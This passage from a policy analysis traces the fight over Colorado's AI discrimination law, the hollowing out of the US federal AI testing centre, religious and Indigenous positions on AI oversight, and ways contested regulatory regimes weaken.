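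The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. This was the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order on such laws, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The judge agreed the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to join equal protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as important.

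The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. The department argued that Colorado's law breached the clause by compelling discrimination, because a company that can be liable for unintended gaps will check its results by group and adjust the system until the gaps close. In the words of the department's complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The department also argued that the law's diversity exemption authorised discrimination outright.

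The claim about compelled discrimination is a prediction about how companies would behave. It has some basis, because setting a different threshold for each group is an easy way to close a gap, though it usually makes another measure less equal. But reasonable care could also mean removing a factor that lowers women's scores without predicting job performance, which does not require treating applicants differently by sex. The argument also applies outside AI, since the four-fifths rule already gives American employers a reason to count their hires by group.

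The objection to the exemption is harder for Colorado to answer, because it concerns the text of the law rather than a forecast. The exemption put the state on one side of a dispute over values. The state's defenders could say the exemption lets a college search for applicants it has overlooked. Critics could reply that the state was banning one sort of discrimination while allowing another it approved of.

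In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, who accused the state of making companies adopt "woke DEI ideology". Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, gave an economic reason as well, saying that winning the AI race depended on removing barriers to innovation. He also said that laws like Colorado's would force models to "produce false results". That second claim fits some systems better than others. Altering an accurate prediction of who will repay a loan makes it less accurate, but a ranking of job applicants depends on what the employer values, so there may be no single true ranking to distort.

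No court has ruled on these claims. On the day the department joined, all sides asked for a pause, and on 27 April magistrate judge Cyrus Chung granted one. Under the order, Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation of the law that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a planned motion from xAI. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 one during that legislative session. xAI must file its motion within 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules. By mid-November it had not filed, and the case was still open.

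### What the replacement removed and kept

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, within two weeks of its introduction. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No special duty, but existing state anti-discrimination law applies |
| Companies' own checks | Risk management programmes and impact assessments | Neither, but companies must keep records for three years |
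| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Firms with fewer than 50 staff | An exemption | No such exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to correct many violations |

Companies must still tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can get an explanation of the system's role within 30 days, correct wrong personal data and ask for human review. Developers must document their systems' limits, risks and training data for the companies that use them. The law covers any system that "materially influences" a decision, which makes it broader than California's similar rules, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

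A woman rejected by the hiring software will therefore learn that software was involved and can ask a person to review the decision. But she will see only her own rejection. The gap between 20 and 30 appears only when someone counts all the applicants, and the new law no longer requires the employer to look for it. She can still sue under older discrimination laws if she finds out about the gap. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for stronger rules, complains that many industries likely to use such systems are exempt from even these requirements.

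Colorado's legislators dropped the contested duty on bias and kept the transparency requirements, which fewer people oppose. Idaho's legislators made much the same change in 2019.

### Business pressure or federal pressure?

The Justice Department sued, and Squire Patton Boggs gives the Trump administration part of the credit for the repeal. *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) attributes the new law's content mainly to business pressure and a working group that Polis set up. The paper comes from Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that advises employers, but the dates largely support its account. Polis had asked for changes in 2024. The working group consulted for about six months and published its draft on 17 March 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Senator Rodriguez, who had championed the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement.

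Colorado Democrats also had doubts about the law. Polis publicly supported a Republican plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Weiser opposed that plan, but in May 2025 he had joined Polis and Denver's mayor in a letter calling for a delay to the state's law, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site. The law had few determined defenders in high office when the federal government attacked it.

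But business pressure alone had failed to change the law's substance. In August 2025, legislators postponed an approaching deadline, and they could have done the same in May 2026. By then, however, they had a draft that had been through months of negotiation, and the state was facing a federal lawsuit over the old law. Priebe and Riley think the lawsuit affected the speed of the final two weeks and strengthened the political case for a narrower law. The December order had also named Colorado's law, and the replacement removed the parts that the order's supporters disliked most.

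Business pressure probably determined most of the changes to Colorado's law, and federal pressure helped determine their timing. The two are hard to separate completely, partly because the company that sued over the state's values also stood to save money if it won. The officials who had to give way were Democrats, many of whom already thought the law too burdensome, and the evidence does not suggest that a revolt by conservative voters brought it down.

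### The federal centre before 2026

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The institute could not order companies to do anything. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let its staff test their major new models before and after release.

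The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Trump returned to office, when staff were bracing for layoffs and NIST had no permanent head (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

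Lutnick's remark was at least partly a complaint about values. But the administration kept the centre and gave it a purpose it preferred, testing commercial models for threats to national security and helping American companies. Dropping the word "safety" may have protected the work from people who associated that word with the Biden administration.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director of the federal testing centre. Within days, while he was still being hired, it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Officials said only that they had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a public fight with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology.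 Burns's work at Anthropic is therefore a likely reason for his replacement, though no official has confirmed it. A government could also reasonably worry about a company's recent employee overseeing tests of its models, but that worry would apply equally to OpenAI.

The centre's work grew in the meantime. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release, and the centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails.

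### Trump's allies ask for more

Some of the president's most loyal supporters wanted to go much further. In May 2026 more than 60 of them signed a letter urging Trump to require the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The signatories included Steve Bannon, the podcast host and former White House strategist, and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*.

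The letter compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation. It warned that models could soon, if not already, help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. It called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems, and attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public. Conservatives had used almost the same language against asset managers and health officials, but here they directed it at AI companies and wanted the government to check them.

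Most White House officials disagreed, believing that light regulation would win the AI race. Even those who favoured testing had moved away from government approval. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the administration would accept, but it shows that hostility to AI oversight is not a fixed part of conservative politics. It also matches the polls, in which Republicans supported outside review of the most powerful models almost as strongly as Democrats did.

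### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, having backed away from an earlier version the previous month. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days.

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process in four steps:

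1. Security agencies design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and use them to set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and so become "covered frontier models".
3. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
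4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licensing. The stated reason is that America leads in AI because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order also acknowledges that advanced models bring new national security concerns. Those concerns had gained some urgency because Anthropic had recently held back its Mythos model from general release over its hacking abilities.

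The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that companies could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short, and that the order did not define a covered model or provide new money. It also noted a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether a model follows human values, towards security against attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not take money from AI developers, check the assessments.

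The order gave CAISI no role by name. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, was one of several officials the lead agencies had to consult.

In practice, companies had less choice than the order gave them. Later in June, Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the removal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. The administration had a security reason, since Amazon had raised safety concerns with the Treasury. But without a public standard for such decisions, a company already fighting the government will find it hard to tell a security decision from a political one.

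### The centre stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

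Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on which attacks a model can perform might guide an attacker, and companies may cooperate more freely if testers keep their findings private. But some officials thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were also quarrelling over AI policy, so competition between offices may partly explain what happened to the centre.

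Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the order's security aims but asked that the centre keep its mission and publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the centre's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. OpenAI had also called for a stronger centre earlier that month.

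Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department said it had always meant his appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

In August the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that the order had called for. More than a month later it had not published the framework, CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September. Withholding the framework is harder to justify than withholding test results. The classified threshold may have to stay secret, but the government could presumably publish companies' obligations and its own procedures without helping hackers.

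By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the White House does not seem to have taken control of it against the Commerce Department's wishes.

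On 8 November two former officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre needs money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on the technology's risks.

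### A contested rule and a dependent tester

The challenge to Colorado's law was about values. The Justice Department objected to companies having to manage group outcomes at all, so a different attorney general or a more careful audit would not have satisfied it. Colorado could reduce the conflict only by changing the rule, which it did by dropping the duty its opponents most disliked. The state kept an enforcer, and xAI can still challenge what remains of the law.

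The federal centre's critics and supporters largely agree about its job. Bannon's group wanted more testing than it could do, OpenAI wanted a stronger centre, Budd wanted it to publish, and the administration expanded its agreements with companies. Lutnick's charge of censorship was an objection to values, but the centre's change of name and purpose in 2025 dealt with most of that. The centre lost its independence afterwards, when hardly anyone was attacking its work. Choosing uncontroversial tests can therefore protect an overseer from disputes over values without protecting its independence.

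The centre's decline is a fairly clear case of hollowing out, given its secrecy, small budget and lack of a permanent head. The evidence of political capture is weaker, since nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding or spared a favoured company. But outsiders can no longer compare published reports from the centre with their own tests, so they could not tell whether a result had been softened.

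As a result, different groups may come to distrust the centre. Trump's allies asked in their letter for government approval but not for a tester independent of the president, and they may be quite comfortable with one that answers to his staff. Democrats have less reason to be, and they lost trust in the CDC after control of that agency changed. If a Democrat wins the White House and leaves the arrangement in place, Bannon's group may come to see the same tests as another tool of unelected elites.

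## Religious and cultural communities: support for regulation and doubts about whose values it carries

Companies, politicians and activists did most of the fighting over Colorado's law and the federal testing centre. Most of the religious leaders who have taken a position on AI want more regulation, even though some religious communities have fought vaccine mandates and discrimination law for years because of their values. The leaders' doubts are mainly about who will decide what counts as harm, and so far those doubts have produced very little organised opposition.

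### What religious leaders want from governments

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter of papal teaching to the whole Catholic Church, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. He called for robust regulation (Associated Press, *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, 2026) because "new forms of dehumanization" threaten human dignity (quoted in Catholic World Report, *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI*, 2026). He wrote that no machine can replace the grandeur of humanity, which Christ reveals in full. A secular trade unionist could support the same regulation without sharing his belief about Christ, so this is close to the overlapping consensus that Rawls hoped for.

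In June 2025 several committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops had already urged Congress, in the *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), to adopt "a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles". They warned that AI could reinforce existing biases and wanted humans to control every weapon system, Catholic News Agency reported. In September 2026 more than a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill to press for "meaningful safety guardrails" and for laws to protect children online. The bishops' warning shows that concern about biased software isn't confined to the political left, although they did not say how an auditor should measure bias.

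Two evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about AI in May 2025. Samuel Rodriguez heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, and Johnnie Moore served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign. *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* (Perrigo) reports that they welcomed AI that cures diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They suggested an ethical council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, and insisted that America win the AI race, though not "at any cost". Their request was much milder than the one Steve Bannon and other allies made a year later, since a president can ignore a council's advice.

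The widest religious coalition formed to defend states' power to regulate AI. On 24 November 2025, 46 people wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) hosts the letter. Nineteen signatories were rabbis, and others included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They supported a strong federal framework, provided that it left states free to act. Their stated aims included protecting children, stopping sexual images made without consent, and defending workers from "opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making".

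Another signatory was Mat Staver, the founder of Liberty Counsel. This Christian legal group has sued over vaccine mandates and defended Kim Davis, the Kentucky clerk who refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. Staver's defence of AI regulation suggests that conservative Christians do not fear it as such.

The signatories never mentioned discrimination, which probably made it easier for Staver and liberal rabbis to sign the same letter. They also defended the right of states to try "values-rooted policies", a phrase that would allow Colorado and Texas to adopt opposing policies. The letter is good evidence that these leaders want somebody to regulate AI, but much weaker evidence about whether they would accept any particular audit.

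The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, had about 13 million members in 2023. At its annual meeting that June, delegates passed *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which states that human dignity "must be central" to any regulation of AI because people bear God's image whatever they contribute to society. The resolution also calls on "civic, industry, and government leaders" to develop, regulate and use the technology with great care. The denomination's policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, then wrote to members of Congress asking them to develop policy proactively (ERLC, 2023). Its officials have offered regulators a general principle more than specific policies.

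All these leaders appeal to dignity or something close to it, but people disagree seriously about what dignity requires. Oregon's assisted dying law is called the Death with Dignity Act, while Catholic bishops regard assisted suicide as an attack on dignity. If a regulator had to decide whether a chatbot may explain assisted dying to a terminally ill user, people who had jointly called for rules based on dignity would want opposite decisions.

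### Leaders, members and coalitions

A denomination's statement does not show what its members think. Richard Land, who ran the Southern Baptist policy arm for 25 years, said in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions do not bind any individual Baptist, though they are a serious indication of consensus. The delegates who vote on them are also a self-selected group, willing to spend several days at a church meeting. Catholic bishops speak with more authority, but many members still disagree with them. About six in ten American Catholics told the Pew Research Center in 2024 that abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

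Polls of believers mostly concern the use of AI in religious life. In 2025 Pew found that 73% of American adults thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Barna, a research firm that studies American Christianity, found that only about one pastor in eight was comfortable with AI writing sermons, while more than four in ten saw merit in using it for sermon research. These answers are weak evidence of what believers think about oversight. A person who doesn't want spiritual advice from a chatbot might want a regulator to prevent it, or might think regulators should stay out of religion.

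A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, found that Americans opposed, by three to one, adding the ban on state AI laws to the defence bill, with majorities in both parties against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The institute was not a neutral pollster, since Michael Toscano, a senior fellow there, had signed the faith leaders' letter. But the result fits polls by firms without a stake in the dispute, which found that voters of both parties want rules for AI.

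Advocacy groups also influence which religious voices reach the public. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gave journalists the evangelical letter, which only two people had signed. Americans for Responsible Innovation was campaigning against the ban when it hosted the faith leaders' letter. The signatories may believe every word, but a campaign can choose whom to approach, and people who disagree don't appear on the list. A long list therefore shows that some leaders in each tradition agree, but not how many members do.

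Some appeals come from individual congregations. In June 2026 All Saints Episcopal Church in Pasadena, California, prepared a letter for its members to send to their representatives (All Saints Episcopal Church's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The letter opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws and cited AI's influence on decisions about jobs, credit and housing, the main subjects of Colorado's 2024 law. The Southern Baptist resolution, by contrast, relied on the general principle of dignity. One congregation is a tiny sample, but the difference suggests that Christians who agree on the need for rules may want quite different ones.

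### What they want from companies

Religious leaders can influence companies more directly than they can influence the law. Microsoft and IBM committed to principles such as transparency and impartiality when they signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed it in 2023. The principles are voluntary, and no outside auditor checks whether the signatories follow them.

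The American bishops met representatives of technology firms on 16 September 2026 and created a task force on AI the same day. They hoped the talks would help companies prevent misuse and guarantee human oversight, and would show how the Church could contribute to "the moral foundation of AI models" (USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That last aim goes well beyond fair treatment, because the bishops want some influence over the values that developers build in. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José, who chairs the task force, told his colleagues that the Church has "something that Silicon Valley cannot engineer", its long tradition of thought about the human person. He has also acknowledged that bishops don't know much about technology.

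The Associated Press reported that companies are increasingly seeking such advice. An atheist or a Hindu could fairly object if Catholic bishops had private influence over models that everyone uses. The bishops would then face the same accusation that conservatives made against experts, of secretly setting the rules for social media. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing whom they consult and what they change as a result.

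The bishops can also influence companies through their investments. On 18 November 2026 they approved new investment guidelines by 217 votes to none, with one abstention (Christian, *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*, 2026). The 2021 version had drawn ten votes against (InfoVaticana, *Los obispos de EE. UU. actualizan sus directrices de inversión*, 2026). The conference will no longer invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". It will also encourage companies to protect children from online exploitation and to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. The guidelines are optional for dioceses and other Catholic bodies.

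This is ESG investing under a different name, and it relies on an idea of the good that people openly dispute. The same document encourages Catholic shareholders to press companies on abortion and euthanasia. The conservative complaint that ESG investors use other people's shares hardly applies, because the conference is investing its own funds under rules its bishops approved. The guidelines are much less useful as an audit standard, because the clause on AI sets no threshold that an outsider could use to determine which companies fail.

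Religious investors also act together. CBIS, a Catholic investment adviser, leads a group of about 35 organisations on child safety and technology within the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility. It has also joined an investor coalition that presses large technology companies on ethical AI (CBIS, 2026). CBIS earns fees from clients who want this kind of work, so its account is partly marketing. The federal warnings to asset managers about pressing companies could also discourage large religious investors, although few of them own close to 5% of a technology company.

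### What communities keep for their own authority

Leaders who want the government to regulate AI companies still expect to govern the use of AI in their own institutions. Catholic Charities USA's *An Exciting and Fearsome Tool* (2026) helps the network's local agencies decide whether an AI application suits work such as client intake or mental health services. The organization recommends Vatican documents and the University of Notre Dame's DELTA framework, which stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders issued guidance for pastors on their own use of AI, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). Delegates at that year's annual meeting also affirmed the importance of meeting in person for church as technology spreads (Baptist Messenger, 2026).

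Muslim jurists have concentrated on religious rulings. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, held an international conference in August 2025 on training muftis in the age of AI. Such bodies usually hold that software may help a qualified scholar find sources but cannot replace the scholar, because a ruling depends on the questioner's circumstances and someone has to answer for it before God. A regulator that required human review of important decisions would be applying a similar idea for secular reasons.

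Some Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, Jewish leaders have gone further. In 2023 rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State forbade their followers to use AI in any form. Many Haredi communities already use filtered phones and avoid most of the internet, so the ban extended an existing practice.

None of this conflicts with AI audits. Rules about how developers test AI don't require anyone to use it, so a community that abstains doesn't need an exemption. Skver families are more likely to have trouble with a benefits office or hospital that deals with the public only through a chatbot. Colorado's new right to ask for human review of an unfavourable decision would help them somewhat, although it applies only after the system has influenced the decision.

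### Where doctrine could fail an audit

Religious critics reasonably fear that an overseer will classify a belief as a harm. Suppose a state required advice chatbots for teenagers to avoid harmful content about sex, and a Baptist youth ministry offered a chatbot that teaches that sex belongs only in marriage between a man and a woman. One regulator could fail it for harming gay teenagers, while a regulator with different convictions could pass it and fail a secular chatbot for treating sex outside marriage as normal. In the United States, a developer could challenge either decision under the First Amendment, but a small ministry might give up before a court ruled.

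Hiring audits raise a clearer legal problem. Software that shortlisted candidates for the Catholic priesthood would recommend no women, and an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would fail it. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Hosanna-Tabor* (2012) that discrimination law cannot override a religious body's choice of its ministers, and federal law lets religious organisations prefer members of their own faith. An auditor who ignored these exceptions would reopen a conflict that legislators and judges have already settled.

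AI rules can also protect believers. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer people's religion. Minority faiths have particular reason to welcome such rules, since governments have often used surveillance against them.

There is little evidence of organised religious resistance to AI audits. The Catholic bishops, the Southern Baptists and the National Association of Evangelicals have not campaigned against them. But the bishops' task force covers religious liberty, alongside workers, families and democratic institutions, which suggests that they expect some conflict. In *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, the National Association of Evangelicals says that federal and state governments both have important roles in protecting citizens from abuse of AI. No church was a party to the lawsuit against Colorado's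 discrimination law.

Believers may yet resist AI audits, because hardly any audit has dealt with religious doctrine so far. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, and New York's and California's laws deal with catastrophic risk. The lack of resistance to rules that nobody has applied is weak evidence that believers would accept them.

Other communities want more auditing. The NAACP, the largest American civil rights organisation, demanded "regular auditing by government entities" to keep AI from perpetuating racial bias (NAACP's *Ensuring Representation and Eliminating Bias Artificial Intelligence*). If a regulator dropped a discrimination audit to reassure conservatives, NAACP members would have a reason to distrust it, so removing contested tests is not a neutral concession.

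### A Christian test for chatbots

Some Christians have responded to doubts about whose values AI carries by writing their own test. Gloo, a company that sells software and AI tools to churches, introduced its Flourishing AI benchmark in July 2025. Its 1,229 questions cover seven areas of life. Six of these, including health, close relationships and financial security, match the areas in a questionnaire on human flourishing by the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The seventh is faith and spirituality.

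Some questions have a correct answer. For the others, language models act as judges and grade each response against written criteria. They also grade it on other areas that the question touches, so advice about debt could lose marks for ignoring the strain on a marriage. Gloo combines the seven scores with a geometric mean:

overall score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

Here s₁ to s₇ are the scores for the seven areas. If a model scores 80 in six areas and 10 in faith, its ordinary average is 70 but its geometric mean is about 59. Under this formula, a developer can't easily make up for neglecting faith by doing well elsewhere. Gloo initially tested 28 models, and the best scored 72 out of 100. The models did particularly badly on faith, character and meaning.

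Gloo later wrote a version that judges answers by a Christian understanding of flourishing. Its researchers scored 20 leading models under both general and Christian criteria. The Christian scores were about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith. The researchers concluded that the models default to a kind of secularism, in which they avoid taking a religious position and so cannot reason from within one.

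The comparison supports a modest version of the religious complaint. Treating faith as one coping strategy among several is a position that many Christians reject, even if a model's developer thinks of it as neutral. But the size of the drop depends on the criteria. Answers written for everyone will nearly always score lower when judged on Christian reasoning, and presumably on Muslim reasoning too. A chatbot that urged every grieving user to trust in Christ might score higher while treating Jewish or atheist users badly.

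Gloo's commercial interest is another reason for caution, since it sells AI to churches and gains if they conclude that ordinary chatbots are unsuitable. Christians also disagree about the sacraments, the ordination of women and much else, so whoever writes the criteria has to take sides or keep them so general that the test measures less than its name suggests. If the judges share the secular habits that Gloo criticises, they may also be bad at grading theology.

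Still, the benchmark is an AI audit, since Gloo tests other companies' models against a stated standard. It is also more open about its values than most political neutrality tests. A church that disagrees with Gloo's theology can ignore the score. But if a state made the Christian benchmark a condition for buying classroom software, families of other faiths would have the same complaint that Christians make about secular audits.

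### Indigenous peoples and control of data

Many Indigenous peoples have governments and treaties, so their claims about AI rest on political authority as well as shared values. They also have particular reasons to distrust outside researchers. Starting in 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to scientists at Arizona State University, believing the work was about diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

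The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles in 2019. The letters stand for:

- Collective benefit: the people whom the data describe should gain from its use.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should decide how others collect and use data about them.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how they support the people concerned.
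- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The alliance meant the CARE principles to accompany the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under CARE, sharing data may be wrong without the community's agreement.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. It collected recordings of spoken Māori and built its own speech recognition system. It holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and has refused to share them with large technology companies. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech model in 2022, after training it partly on Māori speech from the web, people at Te Hiku criticised this as a new form of colonisation.

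An ordinary discrimination audit could repeat the offence, because an auditor needs recordings of Māori speakers to test whether a speech system understands them as well as it understands English speakers. A civil rights organisation would normally want more such data, since nobody can measure a gap without it. Under the CARE principles, the community may want the test result but refuse to give the auditor the recordings. The developer could let Te Hiku run the test itself and publish only the error rates. The auditor would then have to trust the community, which reverses the usual arrangement.

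Community control also has drawbacks. If the holders of the data refuse all testing, a hospital might use a system that misunderstands Māori patients without anyone knowing how often. Those patients may have had no say in the refusal. A regulator that wants to respect Indigenous authority therefore needs to know who exercises it and how community members can challenge them, and an outside agency is badly placed to settle those questions alone.

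## How contested regimes end or survive

No religious community has yet organised against an AI audit, so nobody knows how a regime would fare if one did. But people who distrusted other regimes have mounted sustained attacks on them. Legislators seldom abolished these regimes outright, because opponents had easier methods, some of which didn't require holding office.

### Seven routes

A distrusted regime can weaken in at least seven ways:

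- Repeal needs a majority in the legislature and usually the signature of a governor or president, so it tends to be slow and public.
- Hollowing out needs only control of the executive. Officials leave the law alone but cut the overseer's staff or budget, keep its findings secret or stop enforcing its rules.
- Political capture also needs the executive, but the side that takes over wants the overseer to stay powerful, because it means to use it.
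- Litigation is open to anyone with a lawyer and a legal injury. Even a case that fails can exhaust a small organisation.
- Widening exemptions need a large number of objectors, and officials who would rather excuse them than punish them.
- Parallel institutions draw away the people who used to follow the official body, which may keep all its powers and still lose its audience.
- Defection is a choice for regulated firms. They can resign from a voluntary scheme, or sometimes move their business beyond the reach of a compulsory one.

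One of these routes often leads to another. Legal costs contributed to the Stanford Internet Observatory's severe decline, and the capture of the CDC's vaccine committee prompted doctors to publish a rival schedule. That schedule drew doctors away from the committee but kept the older standard in use, so a parallel institution can sometimes preserve a regime's purpose.

A regime can begin to weaken through a reasonable concession. Colorado's 2026 AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and businesses asked for more time to prepare. The attorney general's department replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this statement is not binding. The Chamber wants companies to have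 at least twelve months after the final rules appear or, failing that, a policy of leniency in the rules themselves. Businesses have a fair point about uncertainty, but the same flexibility would let a later attorney general enforce almost nothing without asking the legislature. Attorney General Philip Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how to interpret the statement.

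### The cases compared

| Regime | Main routes | Speed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation: US platforms | Litigation and hollowing out of outside advisers, then defection by Meta | 32 months from the states' lawsuit to Meta's announcement | Rules against imminent physical harm, and community notes |
| Vaccine regulation: England's smallpox law | Widening exemptions, then repeal | 50 years | Voluntary vaccination |
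| Vaccine regulation: US federal advice | Political capture, then parallel institutions | 7 months from the removal of the advisers to the shorter schedule | State school requirements and published coverage figures |
| ESG investing: Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Defection | 10 months from the first large American departures to closure | Many banks' own targets |
| ESG investing: SEC climate disclosure rule | Litigation, then the agency's refusal to defend the rule | 12 months from adoption to refusal | The text of a rule that no company has had to follow |
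| Two US regimes: Colorado's discrimination law | Business pressure and litigation, then repeal | 2 years from signature to replacement | Notices, explanations, human review and an enforcer |
| Two US regimes: federal AI testing centre | Hollowing out | 5 months so far, from the order to stop publishing | Agreements with companies and unpublished tests |

The choice of starting dates involves some judgement, but the differences in speed are large. Four of the seven regimes gave way within a year, and none of the four needed a legislative vote to do so. Only the English and Colorado laws were repealed.

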